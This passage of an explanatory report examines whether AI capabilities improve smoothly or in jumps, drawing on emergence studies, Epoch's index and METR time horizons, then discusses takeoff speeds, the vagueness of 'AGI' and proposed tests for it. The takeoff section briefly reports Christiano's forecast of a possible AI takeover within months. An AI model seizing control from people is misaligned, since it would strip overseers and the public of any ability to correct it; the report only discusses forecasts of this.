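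Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way the tests were scored. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument. A benchmark that demands an exact match gives no credit for a long sum with one wrong digit, so scores can jump even when a model's accuracy on each digit improves gradually. When Schaeffer and his colleagues used continuous measures, which give credit for getting closer to the right answer, progress was mostly smooth. They accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

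A pass mark can have the same effect even if a task has only one step. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model's underlying score rises with the logarithm of its size, but the benchmark reports only whether the score exceeds a fixed mark. The result changes from fail to pass at one size, although nothing unusual happens to the model there.

The definition of emergence has a similar weakness. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a hypothetical world in which people had only ever used large models. The models would have the same abilities, but nobody could call those abilities emergent, because there would be no smaller models that had failed.

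The continuous score is better for forecasting, but the exact score is often closer to what the user cares about. A client who wants correct accounts, for example, gains little from learning that the wrong ones were nearly right. So a jump that comes from the scoring can still be a real change in how useful the system is.

### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Later work found sudden improvements that remained even with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different points in their training on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One of its continuous measures was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. A model that gives each of four options a probability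 of 0.25 scores 0.75, while one that gives 0.7 to the right answer and 0.1 to each of the others scores 0.12. Lower scores are better, and a model can improve its score by giving the right answer more probability, even if it still favours a wrong one. Yet this score, like ordinary accuracy, began to improve only once the model's average error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level.

An overall score can also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, they got better at easy questions, then worse, then better again, while on hard questions they first got worse and then improved. These changes offset each other, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on easy questions recovered. Wu and Lo used the separate curves to predict when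 the overall score would start to rise sharply. Emergence was worrying partly because sudden rises seemed unpredictable, but if their method works widely, such rises could be predicted.

Two models of the same size can also learn different skills by chance, because training starts from random numbers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained to add fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous score based on the worst error in each answer. Suppose one in ten small models learns a skill, five in ten medium-sized ones and nine in ten large ones. The average rises steadily, although each model has either learned the skill or not. A company that can afford to train only one model of each size may see failure followed by success, and conclude that the size at which the skill appeared was special.

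The best evidence of a jump in the system itself links the change in behaviour to a change inside the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied models of five sizes, with ten training runs for each. Skills appeared sharply during training when a model learned the relevant attention patterns, which control the earlier words it draws on. However, the largest model had 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than commercial models have.

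The original dispute was still unsettled in 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows which sudden changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

For premise 5, it matters more whether the jumps happen at the same time. If a hundred skills each arrive suddenly but at different times, the system as a whole improves gradually. They would arrive together if they all depended on the same missing ability. That ability could plausibly be in-context learning, which is picking up a task from the text of a request. *From Approximation to Emergence* traces some supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and the ability to infer a task from examples. A large improvement in that last ability alone could raise scores on many benchmarks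 at once.

### The record on Epoch's index

If many abilities had jumped together, an index that combines many tests should show it. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores for each model. Its units are arbitrary. According to the website Globaia, the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, and older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates.

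Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that data from before 2023 are very uncertain. It later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. So progress sped up in 2024, but the index has risen in a nearly straight line since then.

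At first, a one-time jump is hard to distinguish from a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year. If it jumps by 8 points and then continues at the usual rate, it will be 15.5 points higher after six months. If its rate doubles without a jump, it will be 15 points higher. The difference is clear after eighteen months, when the gain is 30.5 points in the first case and 45 in the second.

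The same ambiguity arose over Anthropic's models in 2026. According to thezvi, the public models alone could suggest a single step at Claude Mythos with no change in the underlying rate, but the unreleased models that METR included are inconsistent with that reading. This favours the faster rate, though some of the acceleration may be specific to Anthropic. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of the company's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with competitors. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was.

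### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, where length is the time the tasks take people. It pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records their times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a curve to each model's results, relating the chance of success to task length. A model's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success, and its 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which the predicted chance is 80 percent.

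For example, if *t* is the length of a task in hours, a model's curve might be

*P*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *t*/16).

This model has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours. The same curve puts its 99 percent horizon at about ten minutes. METR doesn't report horizons at 99 percent, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. But an employer who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred should care more about the ten-minute horizon than the 16-hour one. All these horizons measure how long a person would need for a task, and the AI usually finishes several times faster.

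In January, METR (2026) put the 50 percent horizon of GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. METR corrected an error in its method in March, so the exact values have changed. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was at least 16 hours, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours takes about eight doublings.

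Eight doublings over three years is extremely fast progress, but it doesn't require a jump. Greenblatt had thought a jump was possible in 2025, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by reward) and built several models much bigger than GPT-4.

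Whether progress looks steady or explosive also depends on the scale. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year, becoming eight times as long. The same models' progress therefore looks linear on the index and exponential when measured by the horizon.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rose with length much more regularly. A steadily improving model would therefore move quickly from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30, then take much longer to reach 5 hours, although both changes are tenfold. Some of the early growth in horizons may have looked more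 dramatic for this reason.

Although the curves are smooth, results on individual tasks are often close to all-or-nothing. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each task were a chain of equally risky steps, as in the accounts example, GPT-5 should have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Success seems to depend largely on whether the model can do a particular task at all, so a horizon can grow smoothly as tasks move one by one from impossible to reliable.

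### Measurements from November 2026

METR extended its tests in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff graded. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A count of useful designs would have stayed at zero and would not show this improvement. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so the steep rise in their time horizons on coding tasks is a poor guide to how soon they will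 debate philosophy well.

Agents are also improving at real work, but their performance there is much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents raised their success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that required writing the code that runs finished models. Naam calculates that the 80 percent horizon for real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty or ambiguous tasks, and about nine minutes at Google.

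Naam concludes that METR's charts mislead people about real work. They would mislead anyone who read a horizon as the length of an ordinary job, but METR says its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and its testers lack the context a regular employee has. The difference between these tasks and real jobs matters for predicting when a machine could replace someone, because a replacement would need high reliability on messy tasks, where progress started later and is harder to measure.

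### Apes and people

A well-known argument that gradual improvement might not last is based on human evolution. Chimpanzees and people had a common ancestor some six or seven million years ago, and their brains have much the same structure, though a human brain is about three times as large. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, while people have built cities and travelled to the moon. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that fairly small changes to a mind can make an enormous difference to what it achieves. Developers might likewise make a modest change to an unimpressive AI system and end up with a far more capable one.

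Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that natural selection had favoured chimpanzees that were good at things like finding food and dealing with rivals, not at technology. A chimpanzee's brain was therefore far from the best that evolution could have produced for science or engineering. Once our ancestors' survival depended more on tools and on learning from each other, selection could make many easy improvements quickly. AI developers, by contrast, have been looking for useful abilities all along. Christiano therefore expected that before anyone built a revolutionary system, somebody would build a slightly worse version that already had large effects.

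Culture also explains part of the difference between apes and people, since a person who grew up alone would not invent a rocket. Suppose each generation discovers one new unit of know-how and passes on a share *r* of everything it knows. The stock of know-how then levels off at 1/(1 − *r*) units, which is 2 if *r* is 0.5, 10 if *r* is 0.9 and 100 if *r* is 0.99. If nothing is lost, it grows without limit. A small biological change that made people better teachers or imitators could produce a huge difference over thousands of years without making any one person much cleverer.

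That arithmetic supports Christiano's claim that the gap in achievement exaggerates the gap in individual intelligence. It also partly supports Yudkowsky, because a gradual rise in *r* eventually turns a stock that levels off into one that keeps growing. It is less clear whether AI has such a transition ahead of it. Language models learn from much of what people have written, so they have had some of the benefit of culture from the start. But they still can't easily pass on what they learn while working, and a system that could share every lesson with all its copies might improve much faster.

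Christiano's reply is weakest in assuming that developers know which abilities to look for. Learning to predict the next word gave LaMDA a range of skills that, according to Agüera y Arcas, nobody had expected, much as selection for survival on the savannah gave people minds that could do algebra. But once such skills appear, companies compete to find and improve them, which evolution could not do deliberately. The analogy therefore gives some reason to expect surprises, but little reason to expect a single model to make an advance as large as the one from ape to human.

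Gradual progress can also be very fast, so the absence of a jump offers little reassurance. Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, far above any rate the world economy has reached. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, he predicted very rapid progress and a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes such short forecasts as outliers even among people who worry about these risks.

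### When steady progress makes a worker replaceable

Epoch's index and METR's horizons are good evidence that no single model since 2023 has leapt ahead across most of the abilities they test. They are much weaker evidence about individual abilities. In a plain average of 40 benchmarks, for example, a rise from 5 to 95 percent on one benchmark adds only 2.25 points. A large rise of this kind occurred in 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, went from under 1 percent to over 60 percent within six months. An ability that nobody tests could also jump without affecting any index.

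Even steady progress can change an employer's decision abruptly. Suppose a clerk at an insurance company costs £5 per claim and gets 2 percent of claims wrong, and each error costs the company £200. Including errors, the clerk costs an average of £9 per claim. An AI system costs 10 pence per claim but gets 6 percent wrong, so its average cost is £12.10. If its error rate falls by a tenth every quarter, its average cost drops to £10.90, then £9.82, then about £8.85. The system improves at the same rate throughout, but in the third quarter it becomes cheaper than the clerk for every claim the company handles.

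Most jobs combine several tasks, so Amdahl's law applies here too. The company may keep the clerk as long as the system is unreliable at one task, such as talking to a bereaved customer. Companies also differ in wages, error costs and legal duties, so they wouldn't all replace their clerks in the same quarter. The change would be more sudden if many companies used the same model, because one update could make it good enough for all of them on the same day.

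## Why the threshold may have no sharp date

Nobody can name the moment at which a machine first matches people at most cognitive tasks, because there is no agreed way to measure it. An insurance company can name the quarter in which a machine became cheaper than a clerk, because both costs are in pounds and everyone agrees on how to add them up. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said that OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

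A change can be important even if nobody can say exactly when it happened. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether the lack of a sharp boundary means there is no real difference, mostly using the example of a heap of grain.

### A row of a million systems

One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. It seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap either. Philosophers usually credit this puzzle to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC, and call it the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for heap.

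To build the same puzzle for AI, write down a million cognitive tasks that people can do, and imagine a million systems in a row. The first is a calculator that can do only one of the tasks. Each later system can do everything the one before it can, plus one more task, so the last system matches people at all of them. Let *N*(*k*) mean that system *k* is not AGI. Then:

1. *N*(1).
2. For every *k* from 1 to 999,999, if *N*(*k*), then *N*(*k* + 1).
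3. Therefore *N*(1,000,000).

The first premise is clearly true. The second looks true too, since it would be strange to call one system AGI but not another that differs only in being unable to tell a sonnet from a limerick. The conclusion follows by 999,999 steps of ordinary logic, but it is false, because the last system matches people at everything. The same reasoning, starting from the other end and removing one task at a time, would prove that the calculator is AGI. But anyone who rejects the second premise seems committed to saying that, somewhere in the series, one system is AGI and its neighbour isn't.

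The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three conditions for a sorites argument. The cases must lie along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must apply at one end and not at the other. The word is just as vague even though real AI models don't improve one task at a time, because the series can include systems that nobody will ever build.

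The threshold will lack a sharp date only if "AGI" is a vague term and progress is slow enough for people to see some of the borderline cases. A lorry that tips ten tonnes of sand onto a drive makes a heap at a particular minute, even though "heap" is vague, because the sand skips the doubtful sizes. Similarly, if a company went from a system that clearly wasn't AGI to one that clearly was in a single release, historians could date the change. The steady rise of Epoch's index since 2024 suggests that no such leap has happened so far.

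Deutsch would reject the second premise, because he thinks there must be a first universal explainer in the row. But he has no test that would identify it.

### How the argument fails

Most philosophers who study vagueness agree that the second premise is at fault, but they disagree about how.

Timothy Williamson thinks the premise is false. In his view, a vague word has an exact boundary, which depends on how all its speakers are disposed to use it, but nobody can survey those dispositions or work out which boundary they produce. Suppose the first AGI in the row is system 812,407. Someone who says that system 812,406 isn't AGI is right only by luck, because she would have said the same about system 812,407, so she doesn't know it. The theory also explains why the premise is tempting. If the boundary could equally well be at any of 250,000 places, the chance that a particular step crosses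 it is 1 in 250,000, which anyone would round down to zero. But rounding down for every step at once leads to the false conclusion that no step crosses the boundary.

Williamson's theory leaves ordinary logic untouched, but even its supporters admit that it is hard to believe. It is harder to believe about "AGI" than about "heap", because people have used "heap" for centuries and mostly agree about what it means. People have used "AGI" for about twenty years and disagree about its meaning, so it isn't clear how their use of the term could single out one task in a million as the threshold.

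Kit Fine and others think a vague word's meaning leaves many boundaries open. Their theory, supervaluationism, counts a statement as true if it is true on every admissible way of drawing the line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the admissible lines put the first AGI anywhere from system 700,001 to system 950,000. Then it is true that system 500,000 isn't AGI, but neither true nor false that system 800,000 is. The second premise is false, because it fails somewhere on every admissible line. It is also true that some system in the row is the first AGI, but not true of any particular system that it is the first. This is odd, like a raffle with a winner but no winning ticket. The edges of the range also look arbitrary, just as nobody can say exactly when twilight begins.

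Another approach allows statements to be partly true. "System *k* is not AGI" might be completely true up to system 700,000 and then lose 1/250,000 of its truth with each extra task, until it is completely false at system 950,000. In the best-known logic of this kind, due to Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if … then" statement falls short of complete truth by however much less true its second part is than its first. In the doubtful range, "if system *k* is not AGI, then system *k* + 1 is not AGI" is therefore 0.999996 true. Each shortfall is too small to notice, but 250,000 of them add up to 1, the full difference between true and false.

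The theory that truth comes in degrees is probably the most natural description of gradual progress, but it has odd results. If it is half true that a system is AGI, it is also half true that the system both is and isn't AGI. The theory also works best when all cases can be ranked in a single order. The systems in the imaginary row can be, but real models may differ in several ways at once. One might be excellent at mathematics but have no lasting memory, while another has lasting memory but is poor at mathematics, and it may not make sense to ask which is closer to being AGI.

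Diana Raffman and other contextualists look at how people classify the cases. Someone who judges each system along the row in turn will at some point switch from "not AGI" to "AGI". Raffman suggests that the person's standard shifts at the same moment. If she looks back, she will now call the last few systems AGI too, so she never puts two neighbours on opposite sides by the same standard, and never notices a boundary. Brockman described a comparable shift, in the other direction, before the launch of ChatGPT. He told Stratechery that once OpenAI had GPT-4, its staff saw only the flaws in GPT-3.5 and couldn't imagine anyone wanting to use it. GPT-3.5 then became the model behind ChatGPT, whose success surprised him.

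Critics of contextualism object that the sorites paradox is about the cases themselves, here the systems' abilities, rather than people's reactions to them. That seems logically right. But an announcement of AGI is a reaction, usually by people who have just spent months with the previous model, so contextualism may explain such announcements better than it explains the paradox.

On all four theories, the argument fails to show that the two ends of the row are alike, but the theories differ about the date. For Williamson, AGI arrives on an exact day that nobody can ever identify. For Fine, it arrives at some time during the doubtful stretch, but on no particular day. On the third theory, it arrives by degrees. For a contextualist, the date depends on who is judging and what they are comparing. None of the four theories provides a way to find the day.

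Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell wanted to keep vague words out of logic altogether. Majumdar's demand that every claim about AGI specify a distribution of tasks is similar. Most philosophers have given up on removing vagueness from ordinary language, because people need words like "child", "old" and "red" and use them successfully all the time.

### Three causes of a missing date

People may disagree about the date because the threshold is vague, because they mean different things by "AGI", or because they don't know enough about what the systems can do, and each cause needs a different remedy.

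Ignorance is the simplest source of doubt to deal with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes borderline cases that some method could settle from those that no method could. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. If the result is close to the limit, she can consult other charts. The difficulty lies in the word "obese" only if every possible method fails. Similarly, a model's status may be doubtful only because nobody has tested whether it can run a project for six months, and a good test would remove that doubt.

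The term "AGI" is ambiguous. One person may use it for a system that has ten human abilities and another for a system that learns new skills efficiently, so they could give different dates and both be right. The word "child" is ambiguous in the same way, since a fifty-year-old is still somebody's child but is no longer young. Each speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which meaning she has in mind, but testing the system won't help.

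Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, mainly blames the lack of a clear definition. On the Big Technology Podcast he said of AGI that "we never defined that", and he suggested that it might already have arrived without anyone noticing, according to Windows Central. He had earlier called AGI "not a super-useful term", as Fortune (2025) reported. The first remark is a little surprising, since OpenAI adopted a definition in 2018. But Altman has a point, because although that definition also requires the systems to be "highly autonomous", as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes, it doesn't settle how autonomous they must be or how much work counts as "most".

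Those gaps are cases of vagueness, and a speaker can't fill them just by deciding what she means. She can announce that by "child" she means anyone under eighteen, and a contract can define "AGI" in much the same way. Other people may accept the rule because it is useful, but choosing how to use a word doesn't reveal the day on which childhood ends.

In practice, vagueness and ambiguity overlap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a kind of ambiguity in which the possible meanings are close together. "Taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" are neighbouring ways of making "tall" precise, while the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. It also points out that a word like "intelligent" is vague in more than one way. People have to choose which qualities count, how to combine them, and how much is enough. Disputes about AGI are often about the first two choices,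 and a more precise cut-off will not settle those disputes.

It isn't always obvious which cause is at work. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one test and 99.9 percent in another. According to Business Standard, the model was the same, but in the second test the harness, the software around the model, let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. Both scores may be accurate, so the gap need not be a measurement problem. Which score describes the model's ability depends on whether that kind of memory counts as part of the model, and a third test wouldn't settle that. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also said that the games are closed and rule-bound in a way the real world is not. A better test would help show how Astra would cope in less orderly surroundings, because that is a question of fact.

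People can also be too quick to blame the lack of a sharp threshold on a vague term. A snake's tail begins where its ribs end, though the question of where it begins sounds unanswerable. Researchers may similarly find a mechanism that every broadly capable system has and every narrow one lacks, which would show that part of what now looks like vagueness is ignorance. Nobody has found such a mechanism, but the possibility is a reason to keep studying how the models work internally.

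### Five abilities over five years

The threshold may have no sharp date even when everyone knows all the facts. In an example with invented numbers, a company tests its best system once a year on five abilities, each scored on a scale where the median adult gets 1.

| Year | Mathematics | Writing | Planning | Learning | Memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
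| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.06 |

If matching people means an average score of at least 1, the system does so in year 2. If it means a score of at least 1 on three of the five abilities, the system does so in year 3. Requiring four of the five moves the date to year 4, and requiring all five moves it to year 5.

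Monthly tests would make each of these four dates more exact, but the dates would still be spread over three years. If the scores rise evenly between tests, planning reaches 1 four months after the second test, and learning reaches 1 eight months after the third. The date under the rule about averages also depends on which average is used. The geometric mean is 0.89 in year 2 and 1.10 in year 3, so anyone who uses it would choose year 3.

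If these four rules were the only admissible ones, a supervaluationist would say that the system is not AGI in year 1, is AGI in year 5, and is not clearly either in between. Someone who believes in degrees of truth might say that the claim "the system is AGI" is true to degree 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in years 2, 3 and 4, because the system satisfies one, two and then three of the rules.

The rules aren't equally good. As Fourati objected, an average lets brilliant mathematics make up for a hopeless memory. Most people would fail a rule that required every ability, although that sounds like the natural meaning of "matches people". If the five abilities were independent, only one adult in 32 would be at or above the median on all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, it would be one in six. Requiring three or four of the five seems the fairest standard for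 a typical person, but that leaves more than a year of doubt about the date.

A large population would have many more than four rules. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested in 1907 that yes-or-no questions about heaps are badly put, and that it is better to ask how likely people are to call something a heap. Suppose people's thresholds for AGI, measured on some index of ability, form a bell curve with a mean of 160 and a standard deviation of 10. About 16 percent of people will call the best system AGI when it scores 150, half will at 160, and about 84 percent will at 170. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, going from 16 to 84 percent takes sixteen months. Pollsters could find the day when a majority first called the best system AGI, but the system wouldn't have done anything special that day.

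Brockman seems to have something like this in mind. He told Stratechery that AI was about to cross "most people's AGI threshold", perhaps with the previous model, Astra or the next one. At the launch he said AGI had arrived in bits and pieces rather than in one big moment, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026). In an interview with Kantrowitz no more than a year earlier, published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he had still described AGI as being in the future, saying of text models that "it is going to go to AGI".

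This way of talking also suits OpenAI, because welcoming people to an era gets the company some of the credit for an achievement without making a claim that anyone can check. Business Standard notes that the launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI. Still, Brockman's admission that he was wrong to predict a single moment fits the evidence of steady progress, and he had no obvious reason to invent it.

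According to Information Age, he also expects hindsight to help, perhaps by singling out Astra itself. In a couple of years people will know more about what Astra could do. But if people in 2035 all agree on a year, it may be because "AGI" will have a more definite meaning by then. They would be answering a clearer question than people are asking now, perhaps without noticing that it had changed.

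### Twilight

Chen and colleagues argue that we can recognise clear cases of general intelligence even though there is "no 'bright line' test" for it, as quoted by Daily Nous. This is the right reply to the paradox. People can tell noon from midnight even though no exact minute separates day from night.

However, this reply supports premise 4 less than it may seem to. That premise claims that a general system would be a fundamental change. Many vague boundaries separate things that hardly differ in any important way, such as a large pile of sand and a small heap. The lack of a sharp line therefore neither supports nor weakens the premise. Whether the change is fundamental depends on what general systems are like and what they do, not on whether the transition is gradual.

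The comparison with growing up is also weak in that there is no machine that everyone accepts as a clear case of general intelligence. Even Chen and colleagues use human beings as their example. By contrast, everyone knows many people who are clearly adults, and a child who lives long enough will become one.

Unfamiliar cases are especially likely to be borderline, because people don't develop criteria until they need them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Locke's story of a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. It's unclear whether the prince is now the man with the prince's body or the man with his memories. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought past usage couldn't settle such questions, because each person's memories had always stayed with the same body. Similarly, people's mental abilities tend to go together, so nobody had to decide whether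 to call someone "intelligent" who wins mathematical olympiads but can't remember yesterday. AI systems now have this kind of uneven ability, and past usage doesn't settle whether to call them intelligent.

If the transition is long and the profile of abilities is uneven, machines could pass the human level without ever being simply about as capable as a person, much as a June night in Edinburgh passes from dusk to dawn without getting properly dark. In the invented example, the system's status is open to dispute until year 5, when it first satisfies every rule. By then its planning is already twice as good as the median adult's and its mathematics three times as good.

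Even so, machines couldn't surpass people at everything without first being a clear case of AGI, because a system must equal people at all five abilities before it can exceed them at all five, and equalling them satisfies even the strictest rule. But a system could exceed people at most things for years while one ability lags behind. If memory stayed at 0.7 after year 4 while the other scores climbed to 6, 5, 4 and 3, the average would be 3.74, and the system would satisfy every rule except the strictest, which it might never satisfy. Someone who insists on that rule could keep saying that AGI hasn't arrived, even though machines did most intellectual work far better than people. That position may be reasonable, because a poor memory could still keep the system out of many jobs.

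She and her opponents could at least agree on when planning reached 1 and that memory had not. A hospital or ministry that depends on one of these abilities can watch for the date when that ability reaches 1, without waiting for agreement on what "AGI" means.

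## Tests and rules for recognising the threshold

Recognising AGI requires a test of general ability and a score that counts as good enough, and people have agreed on neither. In its September 2026 comparison of GPT-6 Astra with earlier proposals, AGI Society concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the generality of AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

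People can also decide when the threshold counts as crossed. Companies have written AGI into a contract, forecasters have written it into forecasting questions, and safety teams have set limits for particular dangerous abilities.

### Jobs, coffee, percentiles and a bet

The best-known proposals measure very different things:

| Test | What it measures | What counts as passing | Systems in 2026 |
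|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Ability to do people's jobs | Acceptable work in the jobs people ordinarily do | Partial success on samples of office tasks |
| Coffee test | Coping with an unfamiliar home | A pot of coffee | Language models would need a robot to try it |
| Levels of AGI | Depth across many non-physical tasks | For "Competent AGI", at least the median skilled adult | No agreed list of tasks to grade them on |
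| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning the rules of unfamiliar games | No score counts as AGI | 62.7 or 99.9 percent for Astra, depending on the harness |
| Marcus–Brundage list | Ten demanding tasks | Any eight | Partial evidence on a few of the tasks |

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005 as a replacement for Turing's imitation game. A program passes by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share of jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. This share is the breadth *B(t)* from the start of the report, with jobs as the tasks and acceptable work as the standard. Many narrow programs together could also raise the share, so Nilsson urged researchers to build general systems that people could teach.

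The result depends on whether the examiner counts occupations or workers. Suppose one of ten occupations employs 60 percent of all workers. A machine that can do only that occupation has mastered 10 percent of the occupations but could replace 60 percent of the workers.

Current tests cover individual tasks rather than whole jobs. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows that run across several applications, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on another benchmark, with workplace tasks from 44 occupations, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra well below the position its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had held. An employee who completed only 41 percent of her workflows would soon lose her job, though a benchmark's workflows may be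 harder than average.

The coffee test is much simpler. A machine passes if it can go into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Scientific American notes that people often attribute the idea to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Every kitchen is different, so the machine can't just follow a preset list of movements. But a company could build a robot that passes the test and can do nothing else, while a system that could run a law firm would fail if it had no arms.

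IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that tests can overestimate or underestimate intelligence. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to people's nonverbal cues. Other test subjects may seem stupid only because they don't know the testing procedure or can't see the questions properly.

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, a scheme by Morris and colleagues, considers only non-physical tasks, so a system doesn't need arms to qualify. It rates what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. An "Emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. In 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI and found no system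 that was Competent AGI.

The second grade is harder to reach than it sounds because it compares systems with skilled adults. A system's Welsh translations have to match those of people who read Welsh, and its tax returns have to match those of people who prepare them. Hardly anyone is as good as the median translator, accountant and programmer all at once, so a Competent AGI would already have a wider range of skills than any individual. The threshold as most people understand it seems to lie between Emerging and Competent. Astra does far better at research mathematics than at business workflows, so its grade would also depend on which tasks are included, and the scheme doesn't specify them.

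Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, specified ten tasks for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a film the system has never seen, mastering the basics of a new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of reliable code from a description in ordinary language, and converting published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three of the ten require books, screenplays or scientific discoveries of prize-winning quality. Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight tasks as strong evidence that a system's intelligence is general.

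A system that fails all three prize-level tasks can score at most seven, which isn't enough to pass, so any system that passes must do at least one thing that almost no human ever does. Failing is therefore weak evidence that a machine falls short of ordinary people, but a pass would be hard to dismiss. Two systems could pass with only six tasks in common, so even a pass would leave some doubt about what a system can do.

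### Missing results for Astra

Marcus cited the ten tasks in his reply to Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived, and AGI Society included them in its comparison. The society also drew on a survey of older proposals from a 2020 conference. These include the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to produce something its designers can't explain from its design.

The comparison lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. AGI Society adds that Astra has not been directly evaluated on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The existing evidence on Astra covers reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, none of which shows how it would cope in a stranger's kitchen.

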